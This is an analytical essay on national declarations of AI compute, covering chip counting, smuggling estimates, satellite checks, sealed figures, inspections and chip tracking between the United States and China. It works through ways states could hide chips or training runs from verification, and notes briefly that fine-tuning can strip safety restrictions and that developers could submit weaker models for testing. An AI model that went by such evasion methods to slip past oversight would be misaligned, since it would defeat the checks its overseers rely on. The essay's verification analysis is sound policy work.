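Companies own most AI chips, and they often build data centres abroad and rent out the chips inside. Suppose an American company owns 50,000 chips in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer. The United States could declare them as the owner's home state, Malaysia as the host and China as the user's home state. All three declarations would be true, but anyone who added them up would count 150,000 chips. If the United States declared only chips on its own soil, China declared only chips its companies owned, and Malaysia filed no report, nobody would declare the 50,000 chips.

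Something similar may have happened in March 2025. Fortune (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia that month with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking such reports. If the reports were right, China stood to gain new models without importing any chips, and a register of chip transfers would not have recorded the gain. Epoch AI notes that renting foreign chips this way is generally legal under American export rules, with some restrictions on users and uses.

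Researchers who count chips have had to choose between these rules. In its ownership database, Epoch AI assigns the chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft to Microsoft, and does not track where chips are located. A separate dataset, described in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), covers how much compute the leading developers use. A third database uses customs records to count chips by location. From it, Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

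The owner's nationality can also be hard to establish. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS describes a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Some data centres are owned jointly by a technology company and outside investors, who may come from several countries.

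Smuggling also makes chips hard to count. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The Chinese government might not want to declare these chips, and it might not know where they all are.

The best rule is probably for each country to declare the chips located on its territory, because data centres don't move and the government can send someone to count the chips. But neighbouring countries usually care more about who uses the chips, and a user can switch to a data centre in another country within hours.

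### Civilian and military uses

A chip can train a model one day and answer customers' questions the next, and its owner can also rent it to a university for weather forecasting. Google uses its chips to train its Gemini models, choose adverts and serve outside customers. Epoch's researchers say the relative size of such uses at the largest technology companies is "quite unclear to us".

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sort technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how deeply both the armed forces and the civilian economy depend on the technology. If the uses look alike, other states need closer checks to detect cheating. If the technology is used throughout the economy, those checks expose more commercial and military secrets. Arms control agreements are hardest to reach when both conditions hold, because the trade-off between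 openness and security that Vaynman described with Coe is then most severe.

A state could switch AI chips from civilian to military use without changing its declared total, and foreign governments would have trouble detecting the switch. Suppose a state has a million H100-equivalents and its armed forces use 2% of them. If they took over another 20% of the total, military computing power would rise elevenfold, but the state would still declare one million. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that power consumption and similar outside measurements would probably not reveal what chips were doing if a state tried to disguise it.

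States have negotiated limits on nuclear reactors and rockets, which also have civilian uses, so agreement on compute is not impossible. A declaration that sets no limit, like those made to the Register, also needs less proof than a limit would. In practice, states would have to choose between declaring military compute, which other governments could hardly check, and declaring all AI compute, which other governments could check better but would learn little from about the armed forces.

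### What counts as one model

Governments could declare AI models instead of chips, but they would first have to agree on what counts as one model. Training produces a file of numbers called weights, and copying the file costs almost nothing. A developer with enough chips can run 100,000 copies at once. A single declared model could therefore be a research project that nobody uses or a system that does as much work as a large ministry.

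Developers also make many versions of the same model. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, can give a model new skills or remove its safety restrictions. Suppose a company trains one large model, derives two smaller ones from it, and lets 500 customers fine-tune each of the three. An official could reasonably declare one model, three models or 1,503.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best of these open-weight models at cyber tasks and only six to seven months behind the best closed models. A state that downloads it acquires a capable model without buying chips or training anything. Every other state can do the same, so neighbours would learn nothing if a state declared that it had the model.

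### More capability from the same chips

A state's AI can also improve while its stock of chips stays the same, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a state whose declared stock stayed at one million H100-equivalents for two years could by the end train a model that would have needed eight million at the start. Upgrade kits can also improve old tanks without changing the number declared, but far more slowly.

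A reader trying to correct for this would not know what factor to use. Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, so after one year the same chips could do the work of 1.8 to 5.3 times as many chips using the old methods. Their data end in 2023, before developers began to put much more effort into the later stages of training, so the current rate could be different.

The cost of running models has fallen even less evenly. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level and the task. Part of that fall came from cheaper chips and lower profit margins rather than better methods. Developers also keep their best methods secret, so a rival that knew exactly how many chips a laboratory had could still misjudge what the laboratory could build with them.

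### When a model enters service

The Register counts a weapon when the armed forces receive it. The nearest equivalent for a model is its public release, but a laboratory can use a model long before then. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Microsoft added it to Bing search in February 2023 without naming the model, and OpenAI released it as GPT-4 in March. On the Register's timetable, a report based on the March release would have been due on 31 May 2024, 21 months after training ended.

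Counting AI models at release works less well than counting tanks at delivery, because a developer can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Epoch found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. If an unreleased model speeds up research, a developer may gain its largest advantage over rivals before any declaration is due.

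Reporting the end of training would give earlier notice, but developers often keep training a finished model to improve it. Reporting the start would give the most warning, but it would raise the same problems of secrecy and failed projects as declaring weapons research does.

### Few factories and very large buildings

Advanced chips are still easier to track than many weapons in one way, because very few factories can make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, says that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. By contrast, companies in dozens of countries make rifles, which governments are asked to report to the Register. The Board adds that compute is easier to detect and measure than data or algorithms, which people can copy and share.

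Because so few companies sell AI chips, outsiders can estimate the world's stock from company accounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure. These estimates are far too imprecise to reveal a small omission, but a large country that left out two thirds of its imported chips would have trouble explaining the gap.

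Customs records offer another check, much like comparing a seller's and a buyer's reports to the Register. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap alone doesn't prove smuggling, because customs offices can follow different rules, but it gave investigators a specific route to examine.

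Large data centres are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch estimates from satellite images, cooling equipment and other data that the site's computers draw 170 megawatts and provide 81,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts for Epoch's *Satellite Explorer* judged in August 2026 that one building was operating, partly because the fans on its cooling towers appeared to be moving. The world's whole stock of AI computing power in January 2026 would have fitted into fewer than 200 sites of this size, while a single army may keep its rifles in thousands of places.

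A data centre's power gives only a rough idea of its computing capacity unless analysts know which chips it uses. Nvidia rates the B300 at up to 1.4 kilowatts, and Epoch says a data centre typically needs about twice the power of its chips. At those rates, 170 megawatts would support B300s with the computing capacity of about 150,000 H100s, nearly double the estimate for Horinger's older Huawei chips.

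Two estimates of countries' AI computing power roughly agree on the United States but not on China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which lists large clusters, gave the United States about 75% of the total performance in its data and China 15%. Epoch's customs-based estimate gave them 72% and about 10%. The two estimates cover different periods and are not fully independent, since Epoch researchers worked on both. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that figures for Chinese clusters are lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China publishes little. In early 2026, Epoch's map of large data centres covered less than half of the world's estimated AI compute.

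### Chips, clusters, training runs and models

Chips can be counted if states declare them by model and location. As with tanks, imports are easier to check than domestic production, which is becoming more important in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* notes that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain far behind Nvidia in 2028, but it also expects China to produce more of the fast memory that AI chips need. Foreign governments may therefore find China's total harder to check each year.

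Large clusters are the easiest thing to count. A state could not plausibly deny owning a building that draws 170 megawatts, and other governments could compare its declared capacity with the building's power supply and cooling. But a list of large clusters gives only a minimum for the country's total computing power. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could join in one large training run, and 16 such sites with H100s would roughly match Horinger. They therefore recommend tracking chips first and data centres second. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also assume that training across many sites will lose little efficiency, and conclude that checks would have to reach small data centres.

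A training run has a clear unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation. Its size is

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. If Horinger's chips ran at 40% of their rated 8-bit speed, they could perform that many operations in under two days:

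10^25 / (81,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 154,000 seconds

Those two days would look like any others from a satellite. The developer has records of the run, as does the cloud company if the developer rented the chips, but a foreign government does not. A developer could also stay below a threshold by starting from someone else's published model, or by treating one long run as several, much as Russia could divide a military exercise. Declarations of training runs are therefore very hard to check, even though they are precise.

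A national total of models would be almost useless, since officials could set the number by deciding what counts as a model. A government could instead name its most capable models and report when each finished training, how much compute it used and some test results. Other governments would still have to trust the description. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that outsiders cannot reliably verify the inner workings of these systems with current techniques. A developer could also submit a weaker version for testing than the one it uses.

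## Would a national compute declaration build confidence?

No international arrangement yet asks governments to declare how much AI computing power they have. Researchers have drafted several agreements that would require such declarations, but as a starting point for limits and inspections. A more modest version, modeled on the arms registers, would have each government file a national total once a year without accepting any limit.

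### Drafts and official steps

The strictest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Countries would have to register clusters of more than 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary servers. The limit is so low because 16 H100s, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of capacity, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

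*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this draft with seven other proposals. None of the eight relies on a national total alone. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and seven include on-site inspectors.

The Oxford study by Harack and colleagues finds that governments could not verify rules on data centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious work. In November 2026 a group of Chinese and Western scholars took up the same problem in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how the two countries could turn broad goals into claims that each can check.

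On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a smaller step than a compute declaration, a system through which the United States and China would alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Bessent wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers. But a country could alert another to an incident without revealing how many chips it has.

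In November, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). They included the United States, Britain, Japan and India, but not China. None of these steps involves a government declaring its own chips.

### A short form and a long one

Suppose a large country files the short form below. Its figures, and the calculations that follow from them, are illustrative.

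| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| National total | 5.0 million H100-equivalents |
| Date | 31 December |
| Unit | Peak 8-bit speed, as a multiple of the H100's |
| Ownership rule | Every chip on national territory, whoever owns or rents it |
| Size limit | Sites with at least 1,000 H100-equivalents |
| Classified use | Included in the total, with no separate figure |

The size limit decides how many organisations have to report. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds exceed 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, and that 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts. A limit of 16 chips would therefore cover university laboratories. A limit of 10,000 would let a country leave out 250,000 chips by spreading them over 26 sites just below the limit. With a limit of 1,000, leaving out the same number would take 251 sites.

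A longer form would list each site's location, chip models, power supply, owner and main users. It would also divide the year's computing between training, running finished models, research and military work. Other governments could check each entry against satellite photographs, but the form would also give them a list of targets and show which developers were training large models.

Supporters of the short form can argue that it protects these secrets and that outsiders can still check it. They can add that any error outsiders miss is too small to matter, that the total reflects what rivals fear, and that governments will keep filing the form because it is so brief.

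### What a rival can subtract

A total protects secrets less well than it seems to. Suppose company accounts, permits and satellite photographs let outsiders trace 4.7 million of the 5.0 million units:

5.0 million declared − 4.7 million traced = 300,000 untraced

A rival then knows that classified work uses at most 300,000 units, or 6% of the total. The true figure is probably lower, because the remainder also includes small companies' clusters and chips in warehouses. Without the declaration, the rival would have to subtract the 4.7 million from its own rough estimate of the total, which could be wrong by a million or more.

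For now, gaps in chip tracing help keep the classified share secret. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, or 78%. If the 4.7 million in the example were wrong by 10% either way, the classified share could be anything from zero to 770,000 units. Better records of who bought which chips would help outsiders check the total and trace its civilian part, making the declaration both more credible and more revealing.

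Repeated declarations reveal more than a single one. If the next declaration is 12 million and outsiders trace 10.8 million, the untraced remainder has quadrupled while the total has grown 2.4 times. Even if tracing misses about the same share of civilian chips each year, a rival will suspect that secret work is expanding.

A government could treat its classified chips in several other ways.

| Treatment | What the country files | What rivals learn | Main cost |
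|---|---|---|---|
| Omit without saying so | 4.7 million | Nothing about classified use | The declaration is false |
| Omit with a note | 4.7 million, "excluding classified use" | That classified chips exist | Rivals can imagine any number |
| Include in a rounded total | 5 million, to the nearest half million | Between 50,000 and 550,000 untraced | The true total could be 250,000 higher or lower |
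| Give a separate line | 4.7 million civilian, 300,000 classified | The exact number | Reveals the scale of secret work |

Including the chips in one total seems the best of these choices for a large country. The United States has published the total of its national intelligence budget every year since 2007 without breaking it down by agency, which suggests that governments can tolerate publishing a single figure for secret work. A single total would reveal more about a small country. If it declared 20,000 units and its only commercial data centre held 5,000, other countries could guess that the remaining 15,000 were used for secret work.

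### How closely outsiders can check

Outsiders cannot yet confirm a national total to within a few per cent, as the current error ranges show.

| Evidence | Current error range |
|---|---|
| Worldwide sales of each chip | Mostly about 1.5 times in either direction |
| Power of one data centre's computers | Within 1.4 times in 80% of cases |
| Share of the world's AI compute on Epoch AI's site list | 46% in December 2026, with a 90% range of 30–79% |
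| China's total, including rented chips abroad | 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8–4.8 million |

The sales estimates have had one good test. Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% too low. But Epoch adjusted some of its price assumptions in light of the disclosure, so the test was not fully independent. Nvidia also publishes more about its sales than its competitors do.

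Worldwide sales figures don't show which countries have the chips. Even if a national estimate were as accurate as the sales estimates, a country with 7.5 million units could hide a third of them by declaring 5.0 million, and its declaration would still fall just within the estimate's 1.5-fold range.

Site estimates have improved quickly. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) put the coverage of Epoch's list at about 27% in July and 46% in December. Epoch AI compared six estimates for one building at OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas and found that they ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts. Analysts first estimated a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size, because they had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

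Small sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its satellite images and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a hotel or hospital, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Some large sites are also hard to recognise. Epoch notes that Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

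Outsiders can check the United States better than China. An American government that declared too little would need several listed companies to keep quiet about chips that their accounts show they have bought. For China, analysts have to add up four sources, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

| Source of China's compute | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
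|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

A colleague's separate estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models would need, was also about 2.8 million. That agreement is encouraging, but individual figures can change a lot. News of a plot by executives of Supermicro, an American server maker, to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China raised the estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 units to 312,000.

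China may already publish the kind of total the short form would ask for. A reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article cites a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second (one petaFLOP is 10^15 operations) at the end of 2025. If the speech counted 16-bit operations, the total is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. If it counted 8-bit operations, the total is equivalent to only 800,000, and a suspicious reader would conclude that China was hiding more than half its stock.

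### A 5% error

Suppose outside checks improved until they could confirm a national total to within 5%, far better than they can today. For a country with 5 million units, that would still leave room for 250,000 hidden chips. Running for 100 days at 10^15 operations per second and 40% use, they could perform

250,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP

That is 860 times the limit above which Scher and colleagues would ban training, and about 215 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. The assumed speed is roughly that of an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, and training in 8 bits could double the result.

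The same calculation shows how small an error would have to be to rule out a secret training run of a given size.

| Training run | Significance | Chips needed for 100 days | Share of 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | 290 | 0.006% |
| 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk in EU law | 2,900 | 0.06% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Outside estimate for Grok 4, xAI's leading model of mid-2025 | 145,000 | 2.9% |
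| 10^27 FLOP | Ban in two of the eight proposals | 290,000 | 5.8% |

Developers seldom publish the size of their largest training runs, but the largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger than Grok 4's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100s, ten times the number hidden here. The hidden chips would probably not produce the world's largest model, but they could train one on the scale of the leading models of 2025, using better methods than developers had then.

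Hiding 250,000 chips in one place would be difficult. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a data centre in Nebraska with an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents, whose computers draw 237 megawatts. If the 250,000 chips were split evenly among 25 sites, each site would have 10,000 chips and be near the limit of what satellites reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think a country actively hiding a site might conceal even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though not easily.

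An honest country could also be 5% wrong by counting on the wrong day. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a stock grows 5% in about 15 days, so a ministry that used 16 December figures in a declaration dated 31 December would leave out as many chips as the cheat in the example.

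Whether a 5% error in the total matters depends on what the reader wants to know. If two rivals have 5 million and 3 million units, an error of that size won't lead either to misjudge who is ahead. But a government worried about one secret project would learn almost nothing from the total.

### What rivals fear

A country could secretly train a dangerous model on chips it has declared. The 5 million units in the example are enough for 20 runs of 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP at once, and the declaration would be true whatever the chips were doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that even under a treaty with inspections, a violator with only small secret data centres would want to use monitored clusters as well, because they provide so much more compute. Without inspectors, using declared chips would be even less risky, because outsiders cannot see what they are computing.

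The rule for deciding which country declares a chip causes another problem. If the rule were based on territory, then on ChinaTalk's central estimates China would declare about 1.8 million units and leave out the 1 million that its companies rent abroad, more than a third of what they can use. The host countries might declare those chips, but a national total would not show who uses them, and even Epoch AI often cannot identify the users.

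Totals are also a poor warning of a compute build-up. A country whose compute rose from 5 million units to 16.5 million in a year would only have kept pace with the world, whereas its neighbours would be alarmed if its tank force grew that fast. Readers could recognise an unusual increase only by comparing it with other countries' totals, so most of the large holders would need to file.

Rivals can learn something useful from the short form when the declaring country has few chips. A country with 50,000 units could perform at most about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days on its own territory, so rivals who believed its declaration could rule out a larger domestic run in that time. But governments worry more about countries with many chips.

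### Would governments keep filing?

As with reports of military spending, which governments file matters more than how many do. The United States and China have received about 82% of the world's AI compute since 2022, so their declarations alone could cover most of it. If either stopped filing, the other would have little reason to continue.

Both countries have gaps in their arms reports. China's longest gap followed a dispute over Taiwan. Taiwan would be an even harder subject in a compute register, because it makes most of the advanced chips and has its own data centres.

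A truthful total could also reduce China's supply of chips. If China declared 1.8 million units on its territory, American officials could subtract legal imports and estimated domestic production, leaving about 450,000 that were probably smuggled in. ChinaTalk argues for a credible figure partly because it would help the United States judge how well its export controls work. Chinese officials could reasonably see an American request for transparency as a request to help enforce those controls.

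The United States would have trouble filling in the longer form. ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud companies how much of their compute served firms based in China, and none would say. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but according to ChinaTalk, the government has yet to put it into effect. Counting chips on American soil would be easier, since a few companies own most of them.

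Supporters can reply that a country could make filing almost automatic. If its law required companies to report their chips every quarter, an official would only have to add up the figures, and the system would keep working when staff changed. That would remove the problem that arms officials in South East Asia complain about, but a minister could still order the official not to send the total.

Governments may also like to publish compute figures, because most see compute as a sign of economic success. This would encourage more of them to take part but make their figures less accurate. A government that wants to attract investors could count chips it has ordered but not installed, much as a NATO member might overstate its military spending.

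### Inspectors, sealed figures, visits and chip tracking

Governments could strengthen the short form without publishing the long one. The main additions differ in what they reveal and to whom.

| Addition | What it adds | What it exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site list shown only to inspectors | Separate entries that photographs can contradict | Locations and sizes, to the inspecting body | Unlisted sites |
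| Sealed figures | Proof that the country has not changed its list since filing | Almost nothing until someone opens an entry | False entries |
| Random visits | A count of real chips | The layout and equipment of the sites visited | Unlisted sites |
| Chip tracking | A record of each new chip from the factory onwards | Owners and locations, to whoever runs the system | Older chips, and those from factories outside the system |

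A confidential site list would let inspectors check each entry against power supplies and satellite photographs. They could also use commercial directories, though the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that these vary in completeness and accuracy. The country would have to trust the inspectors to keep the list secret, since a leak would help saboteurs and commercial competitors.

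Sealed figures require less trust. Suppose the country has 500 sites. For each, it combines the number of units, x, with a secret random number, r, and publishes

C = g^x × h^r

where g and h are fixed public values in a form of arithmetic that makes the calculation very hard to reverse. Nobody can work out x from C, and the country cannot later pretend that it sealed a different number. Multiplying all 500 results produces a seal on the sum of the 500 figures. The country can therefore reveal only the sum of the xs and the sum of the rs, and anyone can check that the sealed entries add up to 5.0 million. It also has to prove that no entry is negative, because a negative entry could cancel out a real site.

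The mathematics shows that the list is fixed and adds up, but not that it is true. For that, someone has to visit. If inspectors choose 20 of the 500 sites at random, the country opens only those 20 entries, and the other 480 stay sealed. Suppose it has hidden 250,000 units by understating 50 sites by 5,000 each. The chance that at least one visit reaches a false entry is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research suggests modelling such visits on those under the START treaties on nuclear weapons. Inspectors would count the chips, look for tampering and perhaps leave cameras behind, but they would not need to see the models. The number of chips would also be harder to disguise than the number of tanks, because a rack of current chips weighs more than a tonne and needs its own power and cooling.

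Like visits under the Vienna Document, these would miss anything the country left off its list. Nuclear inspectors learned this in Iraq, which until the 1991 war had run a secret programme alongside its declared sites. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they now combine records of declared material with visits, cameras, satellite images and environmental samples. Swabs can pick up uranium particles, but a hidden data centre leaves few traces besides its heat and electricity use. Requiring cloud companies to report their customers would not reveal the data centre if its owner used the chips without renting them out. Inspectors would need the right to demand entry to unlisted buildings, which most armed forces would resist.

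Chip tracking is the best protection against unlisted sites, because it begins at the few factories that make advanced chips. If the world's stock of compute keeps growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, chips made after tracking begins will provide about 70% of it after one year and 91% after two. But older chips would remain untracked, and 250,000 of them could still do the training run in the example.

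Some methods can track a chip after it leaves the factory. A server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the delay before the chip replies limits how far away it can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres and cannot be in Beijing. MIRI warns that a well-equipped attacker could extract the chip's secret key and have another device near the server answer instead.

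American interest in this method is growing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites Reuters on location software that Nvidia had built by December 2025. It also cites a House committee's approval in March 2026 of the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. China has been hostile. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Beijing might accept a jointly run system more readily than an American one, but it would then have to let foreigners record Huawei's production too.

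None of these additions shows what the chips are computing. MIRI suggests that data centres keep logs and that inspectors repeat a sample of the work on hardware both sides trust. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that rival governments would verify together and that could run such checks without revealing the code or data. Such a data centre would go much further than a declaration, and governments have not yet built one.
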